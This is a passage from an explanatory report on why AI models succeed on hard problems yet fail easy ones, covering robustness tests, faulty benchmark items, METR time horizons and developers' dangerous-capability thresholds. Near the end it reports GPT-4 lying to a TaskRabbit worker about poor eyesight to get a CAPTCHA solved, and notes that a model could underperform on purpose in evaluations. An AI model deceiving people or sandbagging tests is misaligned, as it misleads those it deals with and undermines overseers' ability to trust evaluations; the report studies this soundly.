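| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple changes made almost no difference to the two best models, but MetaMath-13B had clearly memorised material. After a simple change, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the public training set and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

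The drop after a hard change is more difficult to interpret, because the students were told to make these problems require more advanced skills. The errors are better evidence. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the chance that they were sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and each must sit beside the next speaker. The second speaker must then be in the middle, which reduces the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

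Claude solved the altered problem in ten of 20 attempts, and only about three of its ten errors were of this kind. Huang and colleagues also inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and blamed 40% on memorised methods. With only 20 cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%.

Other researchers make problems harder on purpose and still describe the result as a lack of robustness. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite competition problems and rewarded it for raising their difficulty, as estimated from the answers of 35 language models. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.73% across 26 models. But under the Rasch model, a solver with a 90% chance of solving a problem drops to 77% if the problem becomes one logit harder, however robust the solver is. A fall in accuracy demonstrates fragility only if it is larger than expected from the added difficulty.

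### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) uses a much simpler problem, called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different values of $N$ and $M$, none above 7, and gave each version to every model at least 30 times. GPT-4 tried each version 60 times, and got one right almost every time and another almost never.

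Chance can't explain a difference that large, so this is much better evidence of fragility than the variation between versions of GSM-Symbolic. The numbers are also too small for the arithmetic to matter. As a control, the researchers asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The models answered these reliably whatever the numbers were, even though the total number of girls is also $M+1$. They could evidently read the numbers, add one and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they went wrong when they had to count the girls from her brother's point of view.

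The question's possible ambiguity doesn't explain why a model succeeds with one pair of numbers and fails with another. Alice's brother could have a half-sister who is not related to Alice, but he could have one whatever the numbers are. The researchers also wrote a version about friends, with an added sentence to remove any ambiguity, and found similar fluctuations.

Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better on average, but their results still varied widely. If later models solve the problem every time, it will be hard to know why, because the problem is now famous and they may have been trained on it. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at first, but did well on all the variations after training on problems of this type.

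### Rewording an instruction

Rewording a request is the easiest change to justify, and Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study had already worded every item in 15 ways. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models succeed on every prompt in a group of similar ones. They started with 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They then had a language model write nine variants of each: three rewordings, three with an extra instruction and three with a changed requirement or task. GPT-5 got 95.9% of the original prompts right, but it got every prompt right in only 78.4% of the groups.

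When prompts specified a number of words, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% on single prompts to 88.0% on groups answered entirely correctly, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If Qwen3-32B had had an independent 83.1% chance of getting each prompt right, it would have got only 16% of the groups entirely right. It did better because its errors were concentrated in certain groups.

To see how much the changes themselves mattered, Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompts ten times each. Llama 3.3 70B got 92.1% right on one attempt. Its score fell to 85.6% when all ten attempts at the same prompt had to succeed, and to 71.0% when the original and all nine variants had to succeed. Changing the prompt therefore lowered the score considerably more than repeating it did.

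Some of the variants were probably harder than the originals, though. GPT-5 got 90.4% of groups right when each contained an original and three rewordings, but 86.5% when the three variants had an extra instruction. The first figure is the fairer measure of sensitivity to wording.

### The car wash

In early 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular test of common sense. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance makes walking seem sensible. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, always said "drive", and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times.

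The same model can fail or succeed at a question depending on the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 attempts at the bare question but got 85% right when it first had to set out the situation and the task. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 100 attempts with the same method, but in at most 30% when the method was placed inside a long prompt of the kind that companies use in products.

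One question can't establish how widespread the weakness is, as *BrainBench* (2026) points out. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, therefore wrote 1,145 questions, each of which asks for help with a plan that cannot work. They come in four types:

- A tool lacks a property it needs, such as an open funnel for carrying sand (195 questions).
- The setting stops the tool from working, such as a compass in a strong magnetic field (164).
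- The plan defies time or biology, such as studying tomorrow to raise a mark from last week (301).
- The rules do not accept a substitute, such as arcade tokens at a supermarket (485).

The questions are full of prices, distances and times that could prompt a model to calculate. To avoid the trap, a model had to point out the problem with the question and decline to calculate. In some answers, the model noticed the problem early but calculated anyway, and in others it noticed only after focusing on the numbers. Answers that never mentioned the problem were hard failures. The table shows six of the twelve models.

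| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied | Hard failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

For eleven of the twelve models, these three rates add up to nearly 100%, so the hard failures probably include the answers that noticed the problem late. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but the figure falls to about 56% when it includes the answers in which the model recognised the trap and declined. Answers that recognise the trap and still comply may be of some use, since they can warn the user that, for example, a funnel can't hold sand.

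The researchers fitted a Rasch model to the results and found that questions about unsuitable tools and settings were harder on average than those about time or rules. How natural a question sounded was almost unrelated to its difficulty (a correlation of −0.06).

All twelve models failed the same 207 questions. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared only about 16, so the models clearly tended to fail the same questions. The overlap between individual pairs of models is less striking. Of the questions that at least one of the two DeepSeek-V4 models failed, both failed 85%, but chance would give about 77% because each fails so often. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1, the overlap was 46%, against about 40% by chance.

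These failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They repeatedly rewrote the questions and kept those that fooled a pool of four strong models, all among the twelve tested. They also did not test people, so they are assuming that the questions are easy.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They retested four models on cases where the models had identified the trap but complied anyway, either revealing the trap or asking the models to judge only the claim. More than 90% of the answers were then right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the retest included only cases where the models had already identified the trap.

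In a better test, which covered all the questions, the researchers told two models to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable, without revealing whether anything was wrong. The success rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.1's hard failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4%. Many failures therefore came from not checking. But every question contained a trap, so the experiment can't show whether the same instruction would make the models reject sensible plans.

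### Go programs and sliding puzzles

Go programs have similar weaknesses, so misleading language can't be the whole explanation. The best Go programs have beaten top professionals since 2016. A few years later, researchers trained a program purely to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest. It won nearly all its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't recognise that the ring was in danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

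KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and other researchers tried training repeatedly against new attackers and using a different type of network. These repairs made the original strategy less effective, but newly trained attackers could still beat the repaired programs. KataGo's ability must be real, because nobody could beat professionals by memorising games, but it has gaps in positions that rarely occur in normal play.

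Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on solutions to a million randomly scrambled 15-puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles but failed one that was a single move from completion. Only about one random puzzle in three million starts within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably included no puzzles that started that close.

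The easy puzzle is the final step of a hard one, so every solution in the training data ended with it, but no training puzzle started from that position. The model had learned a method that worked from the starting positions it had seen. It hadn't memorised the hard puzzles, since there are more than ten trillion of them.

### Shallow success or distraction

When a small change makes a model fail, its earlier success may have relied on a memorised answer or a method that works only on familiar cases. Or the model may have the ability but have been distracted. An evaluator can run several tests to tell these two explanations apart.

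| Test | If the success was shallow | If the model was distracted |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind, with nothing misleading | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |
| Each step of the problem on its own | Some steps fail | All the steps succeed |
| A general reminder to check what matters | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Harmless text with the same length and numbers | Depends on how familiar the problem still looks | Little effect |

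The reminder must not give away the answer. If an evaluator tells a model that the car has to be at the car wash, a right answer no longer shows that the model could have worked that out on its own.

MetaMath-13B's success on the training-set problems was clearly shallow, because changing a few numbers made the model fail. Distraction better explains much of the failure in the car wash study, because a general reminder helped so much, although GLM-5.1 still failed more than two in five questions with the reminder. Neither explanation fits the Alice problem neatly. The models could do the steps separately and nothing in the question was misleading, so they may lack the ability to combine the steps.

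Distraction still matters in practice, because real requests are full of irrelevant details and users won't usually add a reminder to ignore them.

### People fail trick questions too

People also use numbers that they should ignore. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children calculated an answer from the numbers. In experiments published in 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked adults how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two" although they knew that the ark was Noah's, so their mistake did not show a lack of knowledge.

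Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the same car wash question, and 71.5% correctly said "drive". He concludes that GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the result doesn't show how consistent any one person would be.

The human result also means that a failure should count for less. On the car wash question, 71.5% is a more realistic success rate for a competent person than the 95% that may suit an ordinary easy question. If someone who didn't realise that the car had to be at the car wash would always say "walk", one failure divides the odds of competence by only about 3.5.

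## Random slips, repeatable failures and faulty test questions

A single answer marked wrong doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again, or whether the answer was really wrong. In an example from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students and wants to take everyone on a trip in buses with 6 seats. It needs $67\times66/6=737$ buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737, then wrote that a bus can't be a fraction and rounded up to 738.

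A score counts one error in each of these three cases. If the model answers 737 on most further attempts, its answer of 738 was a *slip*. If it keeps answering 738, the error is a *repeatable failure*. If the answer key mistakenly lists 738, a model that answers 737 loses the mark for a correct answer.

Rerunning the question can identify slips only if the software draws each piece of text at random. If it always picks the most probable piece, the model will normally repeat its answer even when another answer was almost as probable.

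A few failed attempts are also not enough to show that a model usually fails a question. GPT-6 Astra failed the library shelf question three times out of three, but a model with a 63% chance of answering correctly would still fail all three attempts about one time in twenty ($0.37^3\approx0.05$). After 64 failures out of 64, it would be hard to believe that the model's chance of success was above 5%.

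Rerunning can't reveal a faulty question, because the marker will reject the same correct answer every time. The slip parameter in item response theory doesn't help either, because it would count errors caused by a wrong key as slips. Somebody has to check the question and the key. Vendrow and colleagues saved time by checking only the questions that at least one of several good models got "wrong". Good models' answers often differ from the key when the key is wrong, and from each other when the question is ambiguous. A person still has to decide whether the question is faulty, since models can share a weakness and all give the same wrong answer.

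### At least one success, or success every time

Let $p$ be a model's chance of success on one attempt at an item. If $k$ attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all succeed})=p^k.$$

Researchers usually call the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds pass@$k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed pass^$k$. Pass@$k$ shows whether a model can ever do a task, which is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer. Pass^$k$ shows whether a user can rely on the model. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts give a pass@$k$ of 99.9% and a pass^$k$ of 0.1%, so neither figure can be interpreted without knowing $k$.

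The average score on a whole test isn't enough to calculate either quantity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR reports running GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

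The table compares this with a model that has a 50% chance of solving each task. It assumes that GPT-5's chance on the mixed third was also 50%.

| | One attempt | At least one of six | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| A third always, a third never, a third 50% | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The two models have the same score on a single attempt, but retries help the first one much more. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, and $p$ is the average chance of success, then the chance that a failed attempt fails again is

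$$(1-p)+\rho p.$$

With pure slips, $\rho=0$ and a retry fails half the time. For the pattern in the second row, $\rho=2/3$ and a retry fails 83% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were therefore probably repeatable. The true pattern may be somewhat less extreme, because METR makes only about six runs per task. A model with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time.

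### How many errors were the question's fault

Developers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score about 95% on it, assuming that most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption by cleaning up samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One problem began with ten cattle stalls and later mentioned "each of the twenty stalls". The researchers call the cleaned versions *platinum benchmarks*, meaning that a perfect score should be possible.

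The researchers removed 310 of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen text benchmarks and corrected the answers to another 26, so about 11% were faulty. The fifteenth benchmark asks about photographs, and they removed 352 of its 600 questions. In one of these, the picture doesn't show whether a baby is wearing socks.

The effect on the models' errors varied widely. SVAMP and GSM8K both consist of school mathematics problems, while in Winograd the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

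| Benchmark | Questions | Faulty | Average errors before | Average errors after | Share of errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The usual assumption was therefore about right for SVAMP, half right for GSM8K and wrong for Winograd. One Winograd question was about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

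The average model lost only about five marks on the 27 faulty GSM8K questions, so the models must have given the official answer to most of them. They may have inferred the intended meaning or reproduced an answer from their training data. Faulty questions can therefore be among those a model gets right as well as those it gets wrong. Vendrow and colleagues would have missed any faulty question that every model answered "correctly", and they describe their counts as a lower bound.

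The best models made few genuine errors. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, got 2 of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions wrong. But a model that rarely errs on a benchmark can still fail often on a particular type of question. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out which came first, then gave that one as its answer. The researchers generated more questions in the same format, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models failed more than 85% of them. They also generated variants of Claude's bus problem, and Claude wrongly rounded up in 20% of those where the correct answer was a prime number.

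An evaluator who finds a strange error should therefore rerun the original question and also try new ones of the same type. Rerunning the bus problem alone might have shown only that Claude usually gets it right, without revealing the connection with prime numbers.

These models are from early 2025 or before, and the shares in the table would be different for better ones. The better the model, the more likely it is that an apparent easy failure comes from a faulty question. Suppose 3% of a test's questions are faulty and the model is always marked wrong on them. If the model also gets 10% of the sound questions wrong, the faulty questions cause about 24% of its errors. If it gets only 1% of the sound questions wrong, the faulty ones cause about 76% of its errors.

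### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks usually use another program to mark answers, and that program can also be wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for this reason and because models had memorised fixes. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

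In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too strict. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a program that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. Models often fixed the fault they were told about and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

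The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it's a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If they were all impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not much above the best model's 80.9%. Most of the remaining 19% would then be due to faulty tasks, and treating it as a measure of what models can't do would greatly overstate their limits.

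This audit looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct programs but bad at finding tests that accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both kinds of faulty test in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Human reviewers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while AI agents under human supervision found 200. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the most common problem the human reviewers reported was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

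The best models had reached 80.3% on those 731 tasks, or about 587. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too easy to pass, and others from models guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Ten steps in a row

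The difference between slips and repeatable failures matters most in long tasks. If a model does each step correctly 90% of the time and doesn't retry, it completes a ten-step task $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ of the time.

If the model can try each step up to three times, notices every error, and makes only independent slips, its chance of failing a step falls to $0.1^3=0.001$. It then completes the task $0.999^{10}\approx99\%$ of the time. But if the model always gets one step in ten wrong, retrying doesn't help and the figure stays at 35%.

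| Up to three tries per step | Ten steps completed |
|---|---|
| All errors are slips, and the model notices all of them | 99% |
| Half the errors are repeatable, and the model notices all of them | 60% |
| All errors are slips, but the model notices only half | 58% |
| All errors are repeatable | 35% |

A test that gives the model one attempt at each step would show a 90% success rate in all four cases. To predict performance on long tasks, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often a second attempt succeeds and how often the model notices that it needs one.

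Catching errors early also helps. If the model can check only the finished task, and starts again from the beginning when the result is wrong, three attempts give a $1-0.65^3\approx72\%$ chance of success even if every error is a slip.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come with a step count, so METR measures their length by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure is human working time, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

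METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a human from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

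METR then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

$$P=\sigma(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)).$$

This is item response theory with difficulty fixed as the logarithm of human time rather than estimated, and with $\ln h$ as the ability. The slope $\beta$ varies by AI model rather than by item, and it determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

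The *80% horizon* is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%, and it equals $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's (2026) analysis of the method.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
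| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | just over 1 h | about 11 |

This suite no longer measures the newest models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

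### What the gap says about short tasks

A large gap between the two horizons means that the curve is shallow, so the model's chance of success changes slowly as tasks get longer or shorter. GPT-5's two horizons give a slope of about 0.81, which implies that it should fail about 11% of tasks that take a person ten minutes and 2% of those that take one minute, even though it completes half of those that take over two hours.

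The curve can't show why the model fails short tasks. GPT-5 might have an 80% chance of completing each 25-minute task, or it might always complete 80% of them and always fail the rest. A user could fix most failures by trying again in the first case, but would need to find out which tasks to avoid in the second. Some of the failures might also come from faulty tasks.

Failures on short tasks can even raise a model's 50% time horizon, making it look more capable. METR changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success in Opus 4.6's results. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it shallower everywhere, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks.

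METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, because research suggests that people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Many users would like a 99% horizon, but METR can't measure one with these tasks. In a reply to critics, METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

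### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The main criticism of METR's scale is that its tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be marked by a program, while real jobs often involve vague goals and other people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were in that range.

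*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons expected from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, Naam finds that the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, but the expected horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's Capabilities Index rather than taken from METR's own measurements of those models.

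Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. This would lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% of them to reach 50%. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect model could complete only 80% of the tasks.

In its reply, METR concedes much of the criticism, including that models do worse on messy tasks, that an individual horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to a model. But METR defends the rate of growth. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two in each hardly changes the trend.

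ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this defence. It varied the human times to reflect their uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time.

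The trend is reliable, but human time isn't a good measure of difficulty for every task. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI models. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but it hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5, 20 and 25 minutes, fall in this flat range, so the difference between them means very little.

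Human time predicts a model's success even less well across different kinds of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. It also estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, human effort may not predict success. On a set of paid freelance jobs called SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model completed it. METR acknowledged in a reply that the reason is still unknown.

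## What uneven performance implies for dangerous capability thresholds

A user whose model fails one short task in ten can check its work and try again, but a developer has to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon before anyone has tried. Uneven performance can lead the developer to underestimate the danger because the model fails simple steps, or to overestimate it because the model answers questions only experts can answer, even if it couldn't carry out an attack.

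Developers make this decision with the help of *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests or tighter security against theft of the model. They publish the thresholds in safety frameworks. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

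### Three safety frameworks

The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose present version took effect in July, are descriptions in words:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model can stand in for the few experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
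- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI itself.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which its staff must state whether they believe Anthropic has crossed a threshold and explain why. The evidence for either answer is therefore an argument that the chief executive and one other officer find convincing.

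Anthropic's earlier policies relied more on showing that a model had not reached a threshold. The first, from 2023, specified tests in advance, and GovAI notes that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed tests because they could miss new risks or set off needless alarms. It instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used this standard. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

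OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI tests its models and chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. If a model reaches such a score, OpenAI can investigate further, for example by having specialists probe the model. An internal advisory group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation.

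The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls dangerous capability thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests with alert levels set low enough to leave time to prepare. A model that reaches an alert level gets a closer assessment. A model that stays below it is normally treated as not having reached the threshold, so the reason for a low score matters.

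### The argument that an easy failure rules out a danger

Suppose a model does well at the technical parts of a simulated attack on a company, but can't solve the picture puzzle that a website uses to keep programs out. An evaluator might argue as follows:

1. The attack requires someone to solve the puzzle.
2. The model fails to solve it.
3. The model would still fail after full elicitation, meaning every reasonable effort to bring out its best performance through prompts, tools or further training.
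4. No person, tool or repeated attempt would supply the answer.
5. So the model can't bring about the attack.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Anthropic leaves room for arguments like this one, as it expects that the case that its models won't commit sabotage may at first rely heavily on what the models cannot do.

Many easy failures don't satisfy the first premise. GPT-6 Astra misjudged the gaps on a library shelf, but breaking into a network doesn't require that skill. Even the puzzle may be unnecessary if the attacker can get in another way. Suppose there are five ways in and, for each one, the evaluator is 90% sure that it includes a step the model can't do. If these judgements are independent, the evaluator should be only 59% sure that all five include such a step ($0.9^5\approx0.59$). Morris and colleagues argue that planning a biological attack or a computer intrusion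 rarely depends on one narrow skill, and that it requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. This is a good reason to think that a model needs several abilities to be dangerous, but it doesn't identify a step that every route has to include.

A few failed attempts aren't enough to support the second premise, because a model with even a 5% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries. This is a serious problem for the puzzle, because the website shows the attacker which attempt worked. The test must also measure the step itself, because a model might answer a written question about a procedure wrongly and still carry out the procedure correctly when it can see the result of each action.

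Elicitation is hard to do well, even for a developer with full access to the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Elicitation can make a large difference. In Wu and colleagues' study of trick questions, a general reminder nearly eliminated one model's hard failures.

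Anthropic's first policy told evaluators to use 1% of the computing power for elicitation. Since 2024 the company has aimed to match the effort it expects from an adversary. That is a better standard, but the evaluator has to guess what the adversary will do, and someone who has stolen a model can go on training it for months after the test. A model could also fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but its listed limitations include the possibility that the models are stronger than the company believes.

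The argument from easy failures is weakest at its fourth premise. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model couldn't solve a picture puzzle, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit to do it, with a researcher operating the website for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The puzzle was designed to be easy for people, so many people could have helped.

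The same is true of easy failures in general. The easier a step is for people, the less a model's failure at it protects against misuse, because someone who wants to misuse the model can more likely do that step themselves. A failure at something that people also find very hard is much better evidence of safety from misuse, because a criminal would have trouble finding someone else to do it. Easy failures are more informative about what a model could do without human help, although the TaskRabbit episode suggests some caution even there.

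Doubts about the premises also add up. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, the argument holds with a probability of only 66% ($0.9^4$). The remaining 34% is the probability that this particular failure offers no reassurance. It isn't the probability that the model is dangerous, since a model may be harmless for other reasons. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the evaluator would have to be almost 99% sure of each premise.

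A finding that a model is below a danger threshold can also become outdated when developers find better ways to use the model or train the next one. To allow for this, Anthropic's first policy required tests to show that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective computing power. The company later conceded that it couldn't predict such safety margins with confidence and dropped the sixfold figure.

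### The argument that hard successes show a threshold has been reached

The opposite argument is that if a model can answer questions that only specialists can answer, it could also do the harm that a specialist could.

A model that has memorised the answers may be unable to deal with a new problem. Even if its answers come from real ability, it may lack the practical skills that a person with the same knowledge usually has. Someone who can answer specialist questions in biology has usually spent years in a laboratory, where they also learned to handle materials and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. The exam doesn't test these skills because people who have the knowledge tend to have them too, but there is no reason to assume the same of a model.

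Anthropic's threshold for new weapons requires a model to replace the missing expert through the whole project, from design to use, so good answers to exam questions can't show by themselves that a model has crossed it. Even a model that gets most single steps right will usually fail at a long project if it can't correct its errors.

The argument is stronger for thresholds that concern help to people. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires only that the model help significantly, so what matters is whether it succeeds at the step that was stopping people. If that step used to require one of a few hundred specialists, a model that reliably succeeds at it removes the main barrier, and the person can do much of the rest. If a library book would have done just as well, the model has added little. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the AI models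 of 2023.

When a model solves a hard problem but fails an easy one, the failure is less reassuring about misuse than it looks, because a person could do the easy part themselves and use the model for the part they can't do.

### Weak alone, dangerous with a person

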